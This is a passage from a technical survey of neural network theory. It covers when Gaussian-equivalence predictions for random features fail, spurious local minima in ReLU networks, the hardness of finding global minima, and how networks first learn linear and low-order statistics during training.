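*Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) studies a classification task with the same difficulty. Four Gaussian clusters are centred at the corners of a square around the origin, and opposite corners belong to the same class, so no straight line separates the classes. If the centres are at a fixed distance from the origin, random features transform them almost linearly, and the classes remain linearly inseparable. The classification error depends on the noise in each coordinate multiplied by $\sqrt d/\min(n,N)^{1/4}$. It therefore approaches 50% as $d$ grows unless $n$ and $N$ both grow at least as fast as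 $d^2$.

When the centres are at distance 1 and the noise variance is 0.05, a classifier that knows the centres is wrong on 0.16% of inputs. A ReLU network with four hidden units and all weights trained came close to this optimum with $n$ proportional to $d$. The Gaussian replacement's prediction is correct for random features here, but it does not hold for the trained network.

### Two targets with the same Gaussian prediction

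When $n$ and $N$ are proportional to $d^2$, random features start to learn quadratic functions, and Gaussian equivalence itself can fail. Wen and colleagues showed this with standard Gaussian inputs and two targets, using the Hermite polynomials $\mathrm{He}_2(t) = (t^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $\mathrm{He}_3(t) = (t^3 - 3t)/\sqrt6$, which have variance 1 for a standard normal $t$.

- The single-index target is $1 + 2\,\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x) + \mathrm{He}_3(u\cdot x)$, where $u$ is a vector of length 1. It depends on the input in one direction only.
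- The random-polynomial target is $1 + 2q(x) + c(x)$, where $q$ and $c$ are random combinations of all the quadratic and all the cubic Hermite polynomials in the inputs, each with variance 1.

Both targets have mean 1, quadratic variance 4 and cubic variance 1. The Gaussian model replaces every Hermite polynomial with an independent Gaussian variable, so it predicts the same errors for both.

Wen and colleagues tested the predictions with ReLU random features, using $d = 50$, $n/d^2 = 0.5$ (1,250 examples) and a ridge penalty of $10^{-3}$. They trained with the squared or the hinge loss and measured test error with the squared loss or the 0–1 loss, which counts classification errors.

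| Training loss | Test loss | Gaussian prediction for the random polynomial | Gaussian prediction for the single-index target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | Correct | Correct |
| Squared | 0–1 | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | Squared | Correct | Wrong |
| Hinge | 0–1 | Correct | Wrong |

To see why, suppose we fit a quadratic function directly by ridge regression. Apart from a constant, we can write any such function as

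$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathrm{He}_2(v_i\cdot x),$$

where the $v_i$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. The terms are independent. If every eigenvalue is small compared with the whole, the central limit theorem makes the sum nearly Gaussian. This is the case for the random polynomial: when $d = 50$ and the squared eigenvalues sum to 1, the largest eigenvalue is only about 0.28.

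The quadratic part of the single-index target has just one non-zero eigenvalue, so there is nothing to average. $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$ is a shifted chi-squared variable, which never falls below −0.71 but has a long upper tail. A model that learns part of this target outputs

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x) + s\,G ,$$

where $G$ is nearly standard normal and independent of $u\cdot x$. The chi-squared component does not fade as $d$ grows. In the proportional regime the problem does not arise, because random features cannot learn the quadratic part and $\alpha$ tends to zero.

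If the target is $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$ alone, the squared error is $(1-\alpha)^2 + s^2$, and replacing $\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x)$ with a Gaussian variable of variance 1 does not change it. With $\alpha = s = \tfrac12$, the error is ½ in both cases, but the output has the wrong sign for 29% of inputs before the replacement and 25% after it. Liao and Mahoney's definition of equivalence allows this difference, since it applies only to a chosen quantity.

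Training with the hinge loss also makes the fitted weights depend on how the outputs are distributed around the hinge, not only on covariances. The Gaussian model therefore fits different weights, and even its squared test error is wrong.

### Keeping the target's direction exact

Wen and colleagues repair the prediction with a conditional Gaussian model, which leaves $u\cdot x$ as it is and replaces only the rest. For a single-index target, the hidden outputs $\sigma(Wx)$ become

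$$z = \mu_0\mathbf 1 + \mu_1 r_1\,(u\cdot x) + \mu_2 r_2\,\mathrm{He}_2(u\cdot x) + g .$$

The vectors $r_1$ and $r_2$ contain $w_j\cdot u$ and $(w_j\cdot u)^2$ for each hidden unit $j$. The Gaussian vector $g$ is independent of $u\cdot x$. Its covariance is that of the remaining linear and quadratic terms, plus independent noise for the cubic and higher terms.

The model stays solvable because it has only one non-Gaussian component, or $k(k+1)/2$ if the target depends on $k$ directions. After fixing these components, we can apply the usual methods for Gaussian features to the rest. The cubic terms can stay Gaussian because random features do not learn them at this sample size. For larger powers of $d$, Wen and colleagues expect that the model must keep higher-degree terms exact as well.

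A target can need this correction even if it has no linear part. For example, the single-index target above has no linear part but still depends on $u\cdot x$. The random polynomial has no such special direction, so its conditional and ordinary Gaussian models are the same.

The corrected predictions agreed with the simulations for all four combinations of losses. Wen and colleagues measured how many hidden units a random-features model needs to classify every training example correctly. They ran 60 trials at each setting, with $d = 50$ and 1,125 examples. The conditional model matched the boundary between success and failure, while the ordinary Gaussian model misplaced it.

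The evidence for ReLUs consists of these simulations, because the theorems do not cover ReLUs. The theorems require a polynomial activation function whose linear coefficient $\mu_1$ shrinks as $d$ grows, but the ReLU's $\mu_1$ is always ½. They also require a smooth training loss, which excludes the hinge loss. Under these conditions, the training error of random features converges to that of the conditional model. The same holds for the test error under some further assumptions.

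### Clustered inputs and real images

These experiments used Gaussian inputs. Images fall into classes, so a mixture of Gaussians describes them better than a single Gaussian. The Gaussian replacement can fail for such inputs even in the proportional regime, although it still predicts some quantities correctly.

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, studied linear classifiers trained on random ±1 labels. There is nothing to generalise from such labels, so they looked only at the training loss. They proved that, for the usual convex losses, a mixture whose clusters share one covariance matrix gives the same training loss as a single Gaussian. In their experiments, the training losses on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 also followed the single-Gaussian curves after fixed transformations of the images (ReLU random features for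 CIFAR-10).

Part of this agreement follows from linear algebra. For unpenalised regression with half the squared error as the loss, the predicted loss is $\tfrac12(1 - N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of random labels. Fitting $N$ weights to $n$ random labels removes a fraction $N/n$ of their variance on average, whatever the distribution of the features, as long as they have full rank. The match on images therefore does not suggest that images behave like Gaussian data. The matches for the hinge loss and for penalised regression are better evidence, because in those cases Gerace and colleagues could produce small deviations with an artificial mixture of two clusters that varied in different directions.

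In *Are Gaussian data all you need?*, Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues (2023) replaced the random labels with noisy functions of a linear combination of the features, so the test error matters too. They showed that a single Gaussian gives the right training and test errors if the clusters have equal covariances and the target's direction is unrelated to the cluster centres. With a randomly chosen direction, both errors also matched the Gaussian prediction on the three image datasets after a random feature map was applied. On raw greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the training error still matched, but the test error clearly deviated from the prediction.

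The training error again had to match, because least squares leaves an error of $\Delta(1 - d/n)$ for a linear target with noise variance $\Delta$ and any full-rank inputs. The test error can differ a lot if the clusters have different covariances. Suppose there are twice as many examples as inputs, and two equally likely clusters, both centred at the origin, have variances 0.1 and 1.9 in every direction. The overall covariance is the identity. If $t\Delta$ is the test error in excess of the noise, random matrix theory gives the equation

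$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{st}{1+st}\Big] = \frac dn ,$$

where $s$ is the variance of an example's cluster. For a single Gaussian, $s = 1$ and $t = 1$, so the total test error is $2\Delta$. For the two clusters, $t = 1/\sqrt{0.1\cdot1.9} = 2.29$ and the total is $3.29\Delta$. The training error is $\Delta/2$ in both cases. Here the Gaussian prediction fails even though both losses are squared, because the low-variance examples tell us little about the target.

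Pesce and colleagues also report that universality usually breaks when the target is correlated with the cluster centres. They derive an exact formula for ridge regression with two clusters of identity covariance. If the centres lie at distance 1 on either side of the origin and the noiseless target points along the line between them, then with 1.2 examples per input dimension and a penalty of 0.7, the mixture's test error is 0.281. This is 8/9 of the Gaussian prediction of 0.316.

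However, the Gaussian in this comparison has identity covariance, whereas the mixture has variance 2 along the line between the centres. For these settings, a Gaussian with variance $s$ along the target has a test error of $1.263\,s/(1+s)^2$, which is 0.316 for $s = 1$ and 0.281 for $s = 2$. A Gaussian with the mixture's full covariance therefore predicts the right error. For ridge regression, this example shows only that the covariance must include the spread between clusters. Pesce and colleagues also found deviations for logistic regression, where matching the covariance may not be enough because the logistic loss is not quadratic.

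A natural remedy is to give each cluster its own Gaussian. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (2023) supports this for random features and for images from generative adversarial networks. Goldt and Loureiro (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, had earlier proved conditions for Gaussian equivalence when a one-layer generative model produces the inputs. But according to Wen and colleagues, Mai and Liao found a model where this remedy also fails. Training with squared loss on the true data or on the matching Gaussian mixture gives statistically indistinguishable classifiers, but the classifiers' error on the true data differs from their error on the mixture.

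Using a separate Gaussian for each class does not help either if the classes have the same mean and covariance. *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) constructs such a task. One class is standard Gaussian, and the other differs from it only in the shape of its distribution along one direction. Gaussian replacements would make the classes identical and predict 50% accuracy for every method. Random features stayed at chance even with a sample size $n$ proportional to $d^2$, but trained ReLU networks learned the task with that many samples.

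In a simpler task, where the second class had extra variance in one direction, Gaussian equivalence correctly predicted that random features would approach chance for $n$ proportional to $d$. For $n$ proportional to $d^2$, they did better than chance. Székely and colleagues suggest that the prediction failed there because the direction that separates the classes also dominates the covariance of the features. But they used only $5d$ hidden units, so given Ghorbani and colleagues' limit on width, the random features would probably lose this advantage over chance as $d$ grows.

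In another experiment, networks were trained to distinguish artificial images with sharp edges from Gaussian images with the same mean and covariance. The network whose hidden weights changed least, and was therefore closest to random features, failed even with 1,000 examples per pixel. Networks whose hidden weights changed more learned the task from less data.

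## Bad local minima that the linear theory rules out

Kawaguchi's conclusion for networks with random gates is that every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum. Three training examples are enough to show that this is false for real ReLU networks. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1, and take a network with two hidden units and biases:

$$f(x) = v_1\,\sigma(w_1x + b_1) + v_2\,\sigma(w_2x + b_2) + c .$$

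This network can fit the data exactly, because $\sigma(x) + \sigma(-x) = |x|$.

When $w_1 = w_2 = 1$, $b_1 = b_2 = 2$, $v_1 = 1$, $v_2 = -1$ and $c = 2/3$, each unit's pre-activations are 1, 2 and 3, so both units are on for every example. Their contributions cancel, so the output is always 2/3, and half the squared error is ½(1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9) = 1/3.

If we change each $w$ and $b$ by less than ½, all the pre-activations stay positive, so the network computes an affine function of $x$ on the three examples, whatever its output weights are. The best affine fit to these data is the constant 2/3, which has a loss of 1/3. The point is therefore a local minimum, and it is spurious because the global minimum is 0.

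Without the ReLUs, the same network has a global minimum of 1/3. Adding them lowers the global minimum to 0, but the linear network's optimum remains as a local minimum. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the general relation between linear and ReLU networks.

Kawaguchi's theorem concerns networks without biases, but removing the biases does not help. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, in *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, use the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) with targets 0, 0 and 1. If both hidden units have input weights (1, 1) and output weight 1/6, the network outputs 1/3 for every example. This is the best linear fit, with a loss of 1/3, and both units are on, so it is again a local minimum. But the network

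$$2\,\sigma(2x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\sigma(2x_1 - 2x_2)$$

fits all three examples exactly. The data meet every condition of Kawaguchi's theorem for deep linear networks.

### Most datasets have such a minimum

Yun and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. Their first theorem concerns squared error and networks with one hidden layer, and it assumes that:

- the network has one output and at least two hidden units;
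- no linear model with a constant term fits the data exactly;
- all the inputs are distinct;
- the activation function has slope $s_+ > 0$ for positive numbers and a different slope $s_- \geq 0$ for negative ones.

The network then has infinitely many spurious local minima with the same loss as linear least squares. Almost any real dataset meets the conditions on the data.

For a ReLU, the construction starts from the least-squares predictions $\bar y_i$ and a number $\eta$ below all of them. One hidden unit receives $\bar y_i - \eta$, which is positive for every example, and the output bias adds $\eta$ back. The other hidden units are also active, but their output weights are zero. Small changes to the weights keep every unit active, so they cannot improve on least squares.

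To show that a better point exists, Yun and colleagues choose a threshold $\beta$ between two neighbouring predictions. Two hidden units receive $\bar y_i - \beta + \gamma$ and $-(\bar y_i - \beta) + \gamma$ for a small number $\gamma$. Subtracting the second unit's output from the first and adding $\beta$ gives $\bar y_i + \gamma$ above the threshold and $\bar y_i - \gamma$ below it. With $N$ examples, the loss changes by

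$$-2\gamma\sum_{\text{below }\beta}(\bar y_i - y_i) + \frac{N\gamma^2}{2} .$$

If the sum is not zero, a small $\gamma$ of the same sign lowers the loss. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 0 and 3, the least-squares fit has a loss of 0.75, and adding a step between the first two predictions lowers it to 0.58. The proof needs a more complicated change when the sum is zero for every threshold. This happens in the first example, where all the predictions are equal.

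The slopes can be almost equal. If $h$ has slopes $1+\epsilon$ and 1, then $h(x) + h(-x) = \epsilon|x|$, so a network with output weights of $1/\epsilon$ still fits the first example exactly. The bad minimum at 1/3 also remains, however small $\epsilon$ is.

This proof requires a piecewise linear activation function. For other activation functions, Yun and colleagues prove a second theorem, which covers only their three-point dataset. On that dataset, sigmoid, tanh, arctan, ELU and SELU networks with two hidden units also have a local minimum with loss 1/3 and a global minimum with loss 0.

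*Piecewise linear activations substantially shape the loss surfaces of neural networks* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020) extends the first theorem to any depth, several outputs and most differentiable losses. The extension requires every hidden layer to be wider than the output and excludes activation functions like $|t|$, whose slopes on the two sides of every kink sum to zero. The construction likewise keeps all the examples on the same linear piece in every layer.

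He and colleagues also show what remains of the linear result. They divide the space of weights into cells, within which no gate changes on any training example. For one hidden layer and one output, they combine each unit's output weight $v_j$ with its input weights $w_j$ into $u_j = v_jw_j$. Inside a cell the output is linear in the $u_j$, so a convex loss is convex in them too. They prove that every local minimum in a cell has the lowest loss in that cell. A linear network has only one cell, but different cells of a ReLU network can have different minima. The first example has local minima at three levels:

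| Where the two hidden units are on | Outputs at −1, 0 and 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both at all three inputs | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Both only at 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/4 |
| One only at −1, the other only at 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |

A unit has to switch on or off for some example to get from the first or second row to the third, but the gradient is zero at the minimum, so gradient descent doesn't change the parameters.

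### Whether training reaches them

These theorems do not establish how often gradient descent ends at a bad minimum. In the first example, suppose the hidden weights and biases start as independent standard normal variables. A hidden unit is on for all three inputs if $b > |w|$, which has probability ¼. Both units start this way in one run out of 16. With ten units, all of them do so about once in a million runs. A wide network is therefore unlikely to start in this trap, although the trap exists at every width.

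Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, looked for small datasets on which training fails. In one example, a network with a single hidden ReLU unit is trained on the points (5, 2), (4, 1), (3, 0), (1, −3) and (−1, 3). At one local minimum, the network fits the three rightmost points and outputs zero at the other two, with a squared error of 18. Fitting the leftmost point instead gives an error of 14, but to reach that solution the network would have to stop fitting the three rightmost points.

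They also trained networks on four points in the plane, a flattened version of the XOR problem. Points of one class are at (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.6), and points of the other at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.2). With plain gradient descent, the share of runs that succeeded was:

| Hidden units | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 33% | 66% | 68% | 69% | 86% |
| Sigmoid | 62% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

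The ReLU networks that got stuck were almost linear near the four points. Świrszcz and colleagues suggest that most of the points fell in one linear region, which is how the constructed minima work. They also describe a simpler trap, possible at any depth, in which every unit in some layer is off for every example, so the output is constant and no gradient reaches that layer's weights.

Goldblum and colleagues tested larger networks on CIFAR-10. They trained a linear classifier, which reached a loss of 1.57, and then set the weights of a deep fully connected ReLU network to reproduce that classifier with all hidden units on. Other runs started with unusually large biases. All runs in the table used momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

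| Starting weights | Loss after training |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.006 |
| Copy of the linear classifier | 1.570 |
| Standard, with 20 added to the biases | 2.330 |
| Biases drawn uniformly from −50 to 50 | 2.315 |

The network that started from the linear classifier stayed there, and every hidden unit was still on for every training image. With biases between −10 and 10 and no momentum, the loss ended at 0.22.

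They then repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, a convolutional network with skip connections. Its loss reached 0.00014 from standard weights but stayed at about 2.30 with large biases. The second value is $\ln 10$, the loss of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. This is worse than the linear classifier's loss, so these runs did not end at the linear optimum. The ResNet results include the size of the gradient but not the curvature, so some of the end points may be saddles or plateaus.

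Goldblum and colleagues conclude that bad minima are common but that practitioners have tuned initialisation and optimisers to avoid them. Their experiments support this for starting points with large biases, which nobody would normally use, but do not show that standard training of large networks often gets stuck.

### Learning from a teacher with Gaussian inputs

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, found that training from ordinary starting weights often ends at a bad local minimum. A student network, $\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$, is trained to match a teacher of the same form with $k$ hidden units and orthonormal weight vectors. The loss is half the expected squared error over standard Gaussian inputs, so there is no finite training set to overfit.

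Without biases, each hidden unit is on for exactly half of the inputs, so no network has all its units on everywhere and the earlier construction is impossible. Gate averaging makes the student's output proportional to $(\sum_i w_i)\cdot x$. The loss is then convex in the sum of the weight vectors, and gradient descent with small steps always reaches zero. With the real gates, Safran and Shamir ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of sizes up to 20. These are the shares of runs that ended at a spurious local minimum:

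| Teacher's hidden units, $k$ | Student with $k$ units | Student with $k+1$ units |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

For $n = k = 20$, the failure rate was 94%. The experiments turned up no bad minima with two or more extra units, but they only covered students with up to 20 units in total. The failure rate with one extra unit grows quickly with $k$, so larger teachers may need more than two extra units.

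Gradient descent stops only near a critical point, so Safran and Shamir had to prove that a local minimum was nearby. At each stopping point, they computed rigorous bounds on the gradient, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian and the third derivatives. A Taylor expansion then shows that the loss is higher everywhere on a small sphere around the point than at the point itself, so the sphere encloses a local minimum. The loss inside the sphere is too high for that minimum to be global.

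For $n = k = 6$, five of the student's units almost match five of the teacher's, and the sixth points away from the remaining one. The loss at this minimum is 0.025, compared with 1.02 for the best constant prediction and 0.27 for the best affine one. At $k = 20$ the average loss at the bad minima is 0.033, compared with 3.41 and 0.91 for the same two predictions. Most runs fail, but the student still learns nearly all of the teacher's function, including its non-linear part, so these minima differ from the linear optimum.

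Tian's gradient formula for one ReLU unit, which keeps the gates' dependence on the Gaussian inputs, extends to networks of this kind. For a unit with weights $w$ and another unit whose weights have the direction $e$, the gradient depends on

$$\mathbb{E}[F(e,w)] = \frac{N}{2\pi}\Big[(\pi-\theta)\,w + \lVert w\rVert\sin\theta\; e\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of inputs and $\theta$ the angle between $e$ and $w$. The gradient for student unit $j$ is the sum of these terms over the student's units minus the sum over the teacher's, with $e$ pointing along $w_j$. The first term grows with the share of inputs for which both units are on. The second comes from the gates' dependence on the pre-activations.

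If the gates of the two units were independent and each open with probability $\tfrac12$, the result would be $\tfrac N4w$ at every angle. For a student and a teacher with one unit each, the average gradient would then be $N(\tfrac12w - \tfrac14w^*)$, so training would always end at $w^*/2$ instead of the teacher's weights $w^*$. Tian's formula gives a gradient of zero at $w^*$.

For teachers with several units whose weight vectors are perpendicular, Tian proves that gradient descent from a certain symmetric starting point converges to a saddle. After a particular tiny change to that starting point, gradient descent instead reaches the teacher's weights, up to the order of the units. This is consistent with Safran and Shamir's failure rates, because their starting points were random. Tian also shows that if the inputs have at least two more dimensions than the network has units, critical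 points outside the space spanned by the teacher's weights are never isolated, because rotating the weights around that space turns one such critical point into another.

### What extra width changes

A common reply is that large networks have few bad minima, or only harmless ones. In the spin-glass version of this argument, all the minima lie in a narrow band of loss values. Later proofs rely on the network's width and do not assume random gates.

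Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, consider a network in which one hidden layer has at least $N-1$ units, where $N$ is the number of training examples. Let $F$ be the matrix of that layer's outputs, with one row per example, and let $\Delta$ contain the derivatives of the loss with respect to the next layer's pre-activations. At a critical point,

$$[F,\ \mathbf 1]^\top\Delta = 0 .$$

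If $[F, \mathbf 1]$ has rank $N$, then $\Delta = 0$. If the later weight matrices also have full column rank, the error on every example is at its minimum.

This argument needs a non-linear activation function. In a linear network with $d$ inputs, $[F, \mathbf 1]$ has rank at most $d+1$, however wide the layer is. Nguyen and Hein assume an analytic, strictly increasing activation function, such as a sigmoid or the softplus function $\frac1\alpha\log(1+e^{\alpha t})$, and prove that the rank is $N$ for almost all weights. Gate averaging would remove the non-linearity their result depends on.

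Their theorem does not cover the ReLU. In a whole region of weight space, all the units are on and a ReLU layer has the same rank limit of $d+1$ as a linear one. A steep softplus is close to a ReLU and technically avoids the problem. But with $\alpha = 20$ and a pre-activation of 1, it differs from a straight line by only $10^{-10}$, which would barely affect gradient descent.

The theorem also requires an invertible Hessian with respect to the weights of the next layer, possibly together with those of some later layers. If the wide layer has $N$ or more units, $[F, \mathbf 1]$ has more columns than rows, so we can change the next layer's weights in some direction without affecting any training output. The Hessian is zero in that direction, so it cannot be invertible. The theorem therefore applies only to a layer of exactly $N-1$ units, although Nguyen and Hein also state it for wider layers.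 They argue that adding a small random linear term to the loss would make its critical points non-degenerate, but their proof does not cover the changed loss.

Ding, Li and Sun (2019), in *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, show that width alone cannot eliminate bad local minima. For generic inputs and a large class of activation functions, a network of any depth and width can have a bad local minimum, as long as its last hidden layer has at least two units. This result also refutes a classical theorem about wide sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the absence of bad minima may not be what makes large networks easy to train.

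A weaker claim is still possible. As Yun and colleagues note, Venturi and colleagues proved in 2018 that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys if it has at least as many hidden units as examples. From any point, the weights can then move towards the global minimum without the loss ever rising. The network at the start of this section allows this with only two units:

1. Shrink the output weights 1 and −1 to zero together. The output stays at 2/3.
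2. Change the hidden units to $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(-x)$. Their output weights are zero, so the loss does not change.
3. Move the output weights to 1 and the output bias to 0 in a straight line. The loss is convex in these three numbers, so it falls steadily to zero.

But the gradient at the starting point is zero, so gradient descent does not take this path, and a local minimum on a flat path can still stop training.

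Wide ReLU networks can fit any data because their gates open at different examples. If we project the distinct inputs onto a random direction and sort them, we can use $N-1$ hidden units, each of which switches on just after one example. The output weights then follow one at a time. For the three examples at −1, 0 and 1, this gives

$$f(x) = 1 - \sigma(x+1) + 2\,\sigma(x) .$$

Here the gates must depend on the input. If we replaced them with their averages, only a straight line would remain.

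Soudry and Carmon's theorem also requires the slopes to differ between examples. When all the units are on, only the noise that Soudry and Carmon add makes them differ. Goldblum and colleagues see more promise in proofs that follow gradient descent in very wide networks instead of classifying every minimum. These proofs assume unrealistically large widths, but they keep the gates' dependence on the input.

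### Finding the global minimum is hard

Linear algebra gives the global minimum of a deep linear network under squared error in polynomial time, even with a narrow hidden layer. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, study the problem of deciding whether any weights bring a ReLU network's training loss below a given number. With real-valued weights, this problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for one hidden layer.

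Computers store numbers with finite precision, so Doron-Arad and Mossel also limit the number of bits in the weights. The problem is then NP-complete for deep networks with piecewise-linear activation functions, so proposed weights are easy to check, but no known algorithm finds suitable ones efficiently in every case. The problem is even harder with polynomial activation functions such as $t^2$.

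Unless P = NP, gradient descent therefore cannot reach the global minimum in polynomial time for every ReLU network and dataset. This does not prove that bad minima are the obstacle, since training could also be slow near saddles. The result also concerns only the worst case. The construction above fits $N$ distinct inputs with $N-1$ hidden units using only sorting and simple arithmetic, so the hard cases must involve smaller networks or repeated inputs with different targets.

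## How the approximation weakens during training

The results that justify random gates and Gaussian features assume that the hidden weights are drawn independently of the data. The first training update ends this independence because it adds a combination of the training inputs to every unit's weights.

Take one hidden unit with output weight $a$, and let $g_i$ be its gate on example $i$. If the network's output starts at zero, one gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the mean squared error changes the unit's incoming weights by

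$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta a}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,g_i\,x_i .$$

On training example $k$, the pre-activation therefore changes by $\frac{\eta a}{n}\,y_k\,g_k\lVert x_k\rVert^2$, plus contributions from the other examples. If each input has $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, $\lVert x_k\rVert^2$ is close to $d$, so the first term is about $\eta a\,\frac dn\,y_k g_k$. This term depends on the example's own label, and a new input has no such term.

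Suppose there are as many training examples as input dimensions, $w$ has length 1, $\eta a = 1$, and each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the unit was on for a training example before the gradient step, it stays on with probability 98% if the label is +1 and 40% if the label is −1. For a new input on which the unit was on, the probability is 80%. The gates on the training set now depend on the random labels. With 100 examples per input dimension, each example's own contribution to the change in its pre-activation is a hundred times smaller, and the effect almost disappears.

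### The first steps follow a linear model

Networks often start by learning something close to a linear function. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. Their measure is how much the mutual information between the network's predictions and the labels drops when it is conditioned on the linear classifier's predictions.

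In one task, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a convolutional network to separate the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five. When the network had just reached the performance of the best linear classifier, a linear classifier explained 80% of its performance. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained 31%. For this task, they chose the linear classifier that best fitted the network's own predictions at that moment, which tends to raise the figure. Even so, the remaining 20% shows that the network was not simply a linear classifier, and they note that its decision boundary may be very complex.

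Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can closely track a linear model at first. The neural tangent kernel explains why. If only the first layer trains, the kernel for two inputs of equal length is proportional to their cosine $c$ times the fraction of units that are on for both. For a wide random ReLU layer and nearly orthogonal inputs, this product is

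$$c\left(\frac14 + \frac{c}{2\pi} + \cdots\right) .$$

The leading term, $c/4$, is the kernel we get by replacing each gate with its mean of ½. The next term is small and acts like a constant feature.

Averaging the gates fails on the diagonal of the kernel matrix, where each example is compared with itself and the fraction of open gates is ½ instead of ¼. The ¼ that averaging leaves out lets the network fit non-linear targets, but only slowly. With $n$ examples of $d$ inputs each, and $n$ well below $d^2$, the linear part of the kernel matrix has eigenvalues of about $n/(4d)$, compared with ¼ for the remainder. Gradient descent therefore learns the linear part about 20 times faster when there are 100 inputs and 2,000 examples.

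For this case, the theorem guarantees close agreement for $c_0\,d\log d/\eta$ steps, where $c_0$ is a constant. It requires that:

- the sample size and the width both exceed about $d^{1+\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha$ between 0 and ¼;
- the inputs have mean zero and are a linear transformation of independent coordinates without heavy tails;
- the labels are bounded, and $\eta$ is much smaller than $d$.

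If the inputs vary by a comparable amount in every direction, this is long enough for the linear model to reach its optimum. When only the output layer trains, a ReLU network needs a width above about $d^{2+\alpha}$, and the simple model needs an extra feature that depends on the length of the input, so it is no longer strictly linear in the data.

In a test with 50 Gaussian inputs and 20,000 examples, the network and the linear model had indistinguishable losses for the first 1,000 steps. Networks with four hidden layers, trained to tell cats from horses in shrunken photographs, also followed the linear model for about 1,000 steps. However, these networks used erf, which is almost linear near zero. In a test with ReLUs, where the target depended on the length of the input, the model with the extra feature was much more accurate than the one without it.

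The theorem supports gate averaging less strongly than it may seem to. During this phase, the weights move so little that the network is nearly linear in its parameters, and because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, it is also nearly linear in the data. In a random layer, 43% of units are active for both of two inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9, compared with 25% for orthogonal inputs.

### From means and covariances to higher-order statistics

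Replacing a network's inputs with Gaussian ones could still work after the network stops being linear, if it uses only the inputs' means and covariances. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt tested this in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), using artificial copies of CIFAR-10. For the simplest copy, they fitted a Gaussian to each class and drew images from it, which preserves the class's mean and covariance but removes all other structure. They drew more realistic copies from generative models.

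They trained ResNet-18 from the same initial weights on each copy and measured its accuracy on real CIFAR-10 images. At first, the accuracy matched that of a network trained on the real images:

| Training images | Steps before the accuracies separated |
|---|---|
| One Gaussian per class | About 50 |
| Generative adversarial networks, one per class | About 1,000 |
| A diffusion model | About 2,000 |

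The Gaussian phase ends very early in training. It lasts 50 steps of 128 images each, which covers 6,400 of the 50,000 training images. The full schedule has 200 passes through the data, or about 78,000 steps.

The same order appeared in a two-layer network, in other convolutional networks and in a vision transformer. It may arise because random initial weights average over many pixels, which makes the inputs to the hidden units nearly Gaussian. To test this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It learned faster but in the same order, even though its initial weights were large and strongly correlated. The comparison uses only test loss and accuracy, so networks with matching curves may still disagree on individual images.

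A single sigmoid unit shows that the Gaussian phase and the linear phase differ. Refinetti and colleagues expanded its gradient in powers of the weights. At lowest order, the weights point along the difference $m$ between the two class means. At the next order, they point along $\Sigma^{-1}m$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. The third-order terms bring in fourth-order statistics, which vanish for Gaussian classes. In the experiment, the unit went through these stages in turn and separated two rectangular clusters perfectly, whereas a unit trained on Gaussian copies did not. The first unit's decision boundary was a straight line throughout, so a linear classifier can still depend on non-Gaussian structure. Conversely, the best boundary between two Gaussians with different covariances is generally curved.

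Later work has studied the question in transformers. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) cites two follow-ups from 2024, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* and *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*. More recently, Yang and colleagues measured the language model Gemma 4 and the vision model DINOv3, but only after training had finished, so their results do not show how long an early linear or Gaussian phase lasts in models of that size.

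### One gradient step

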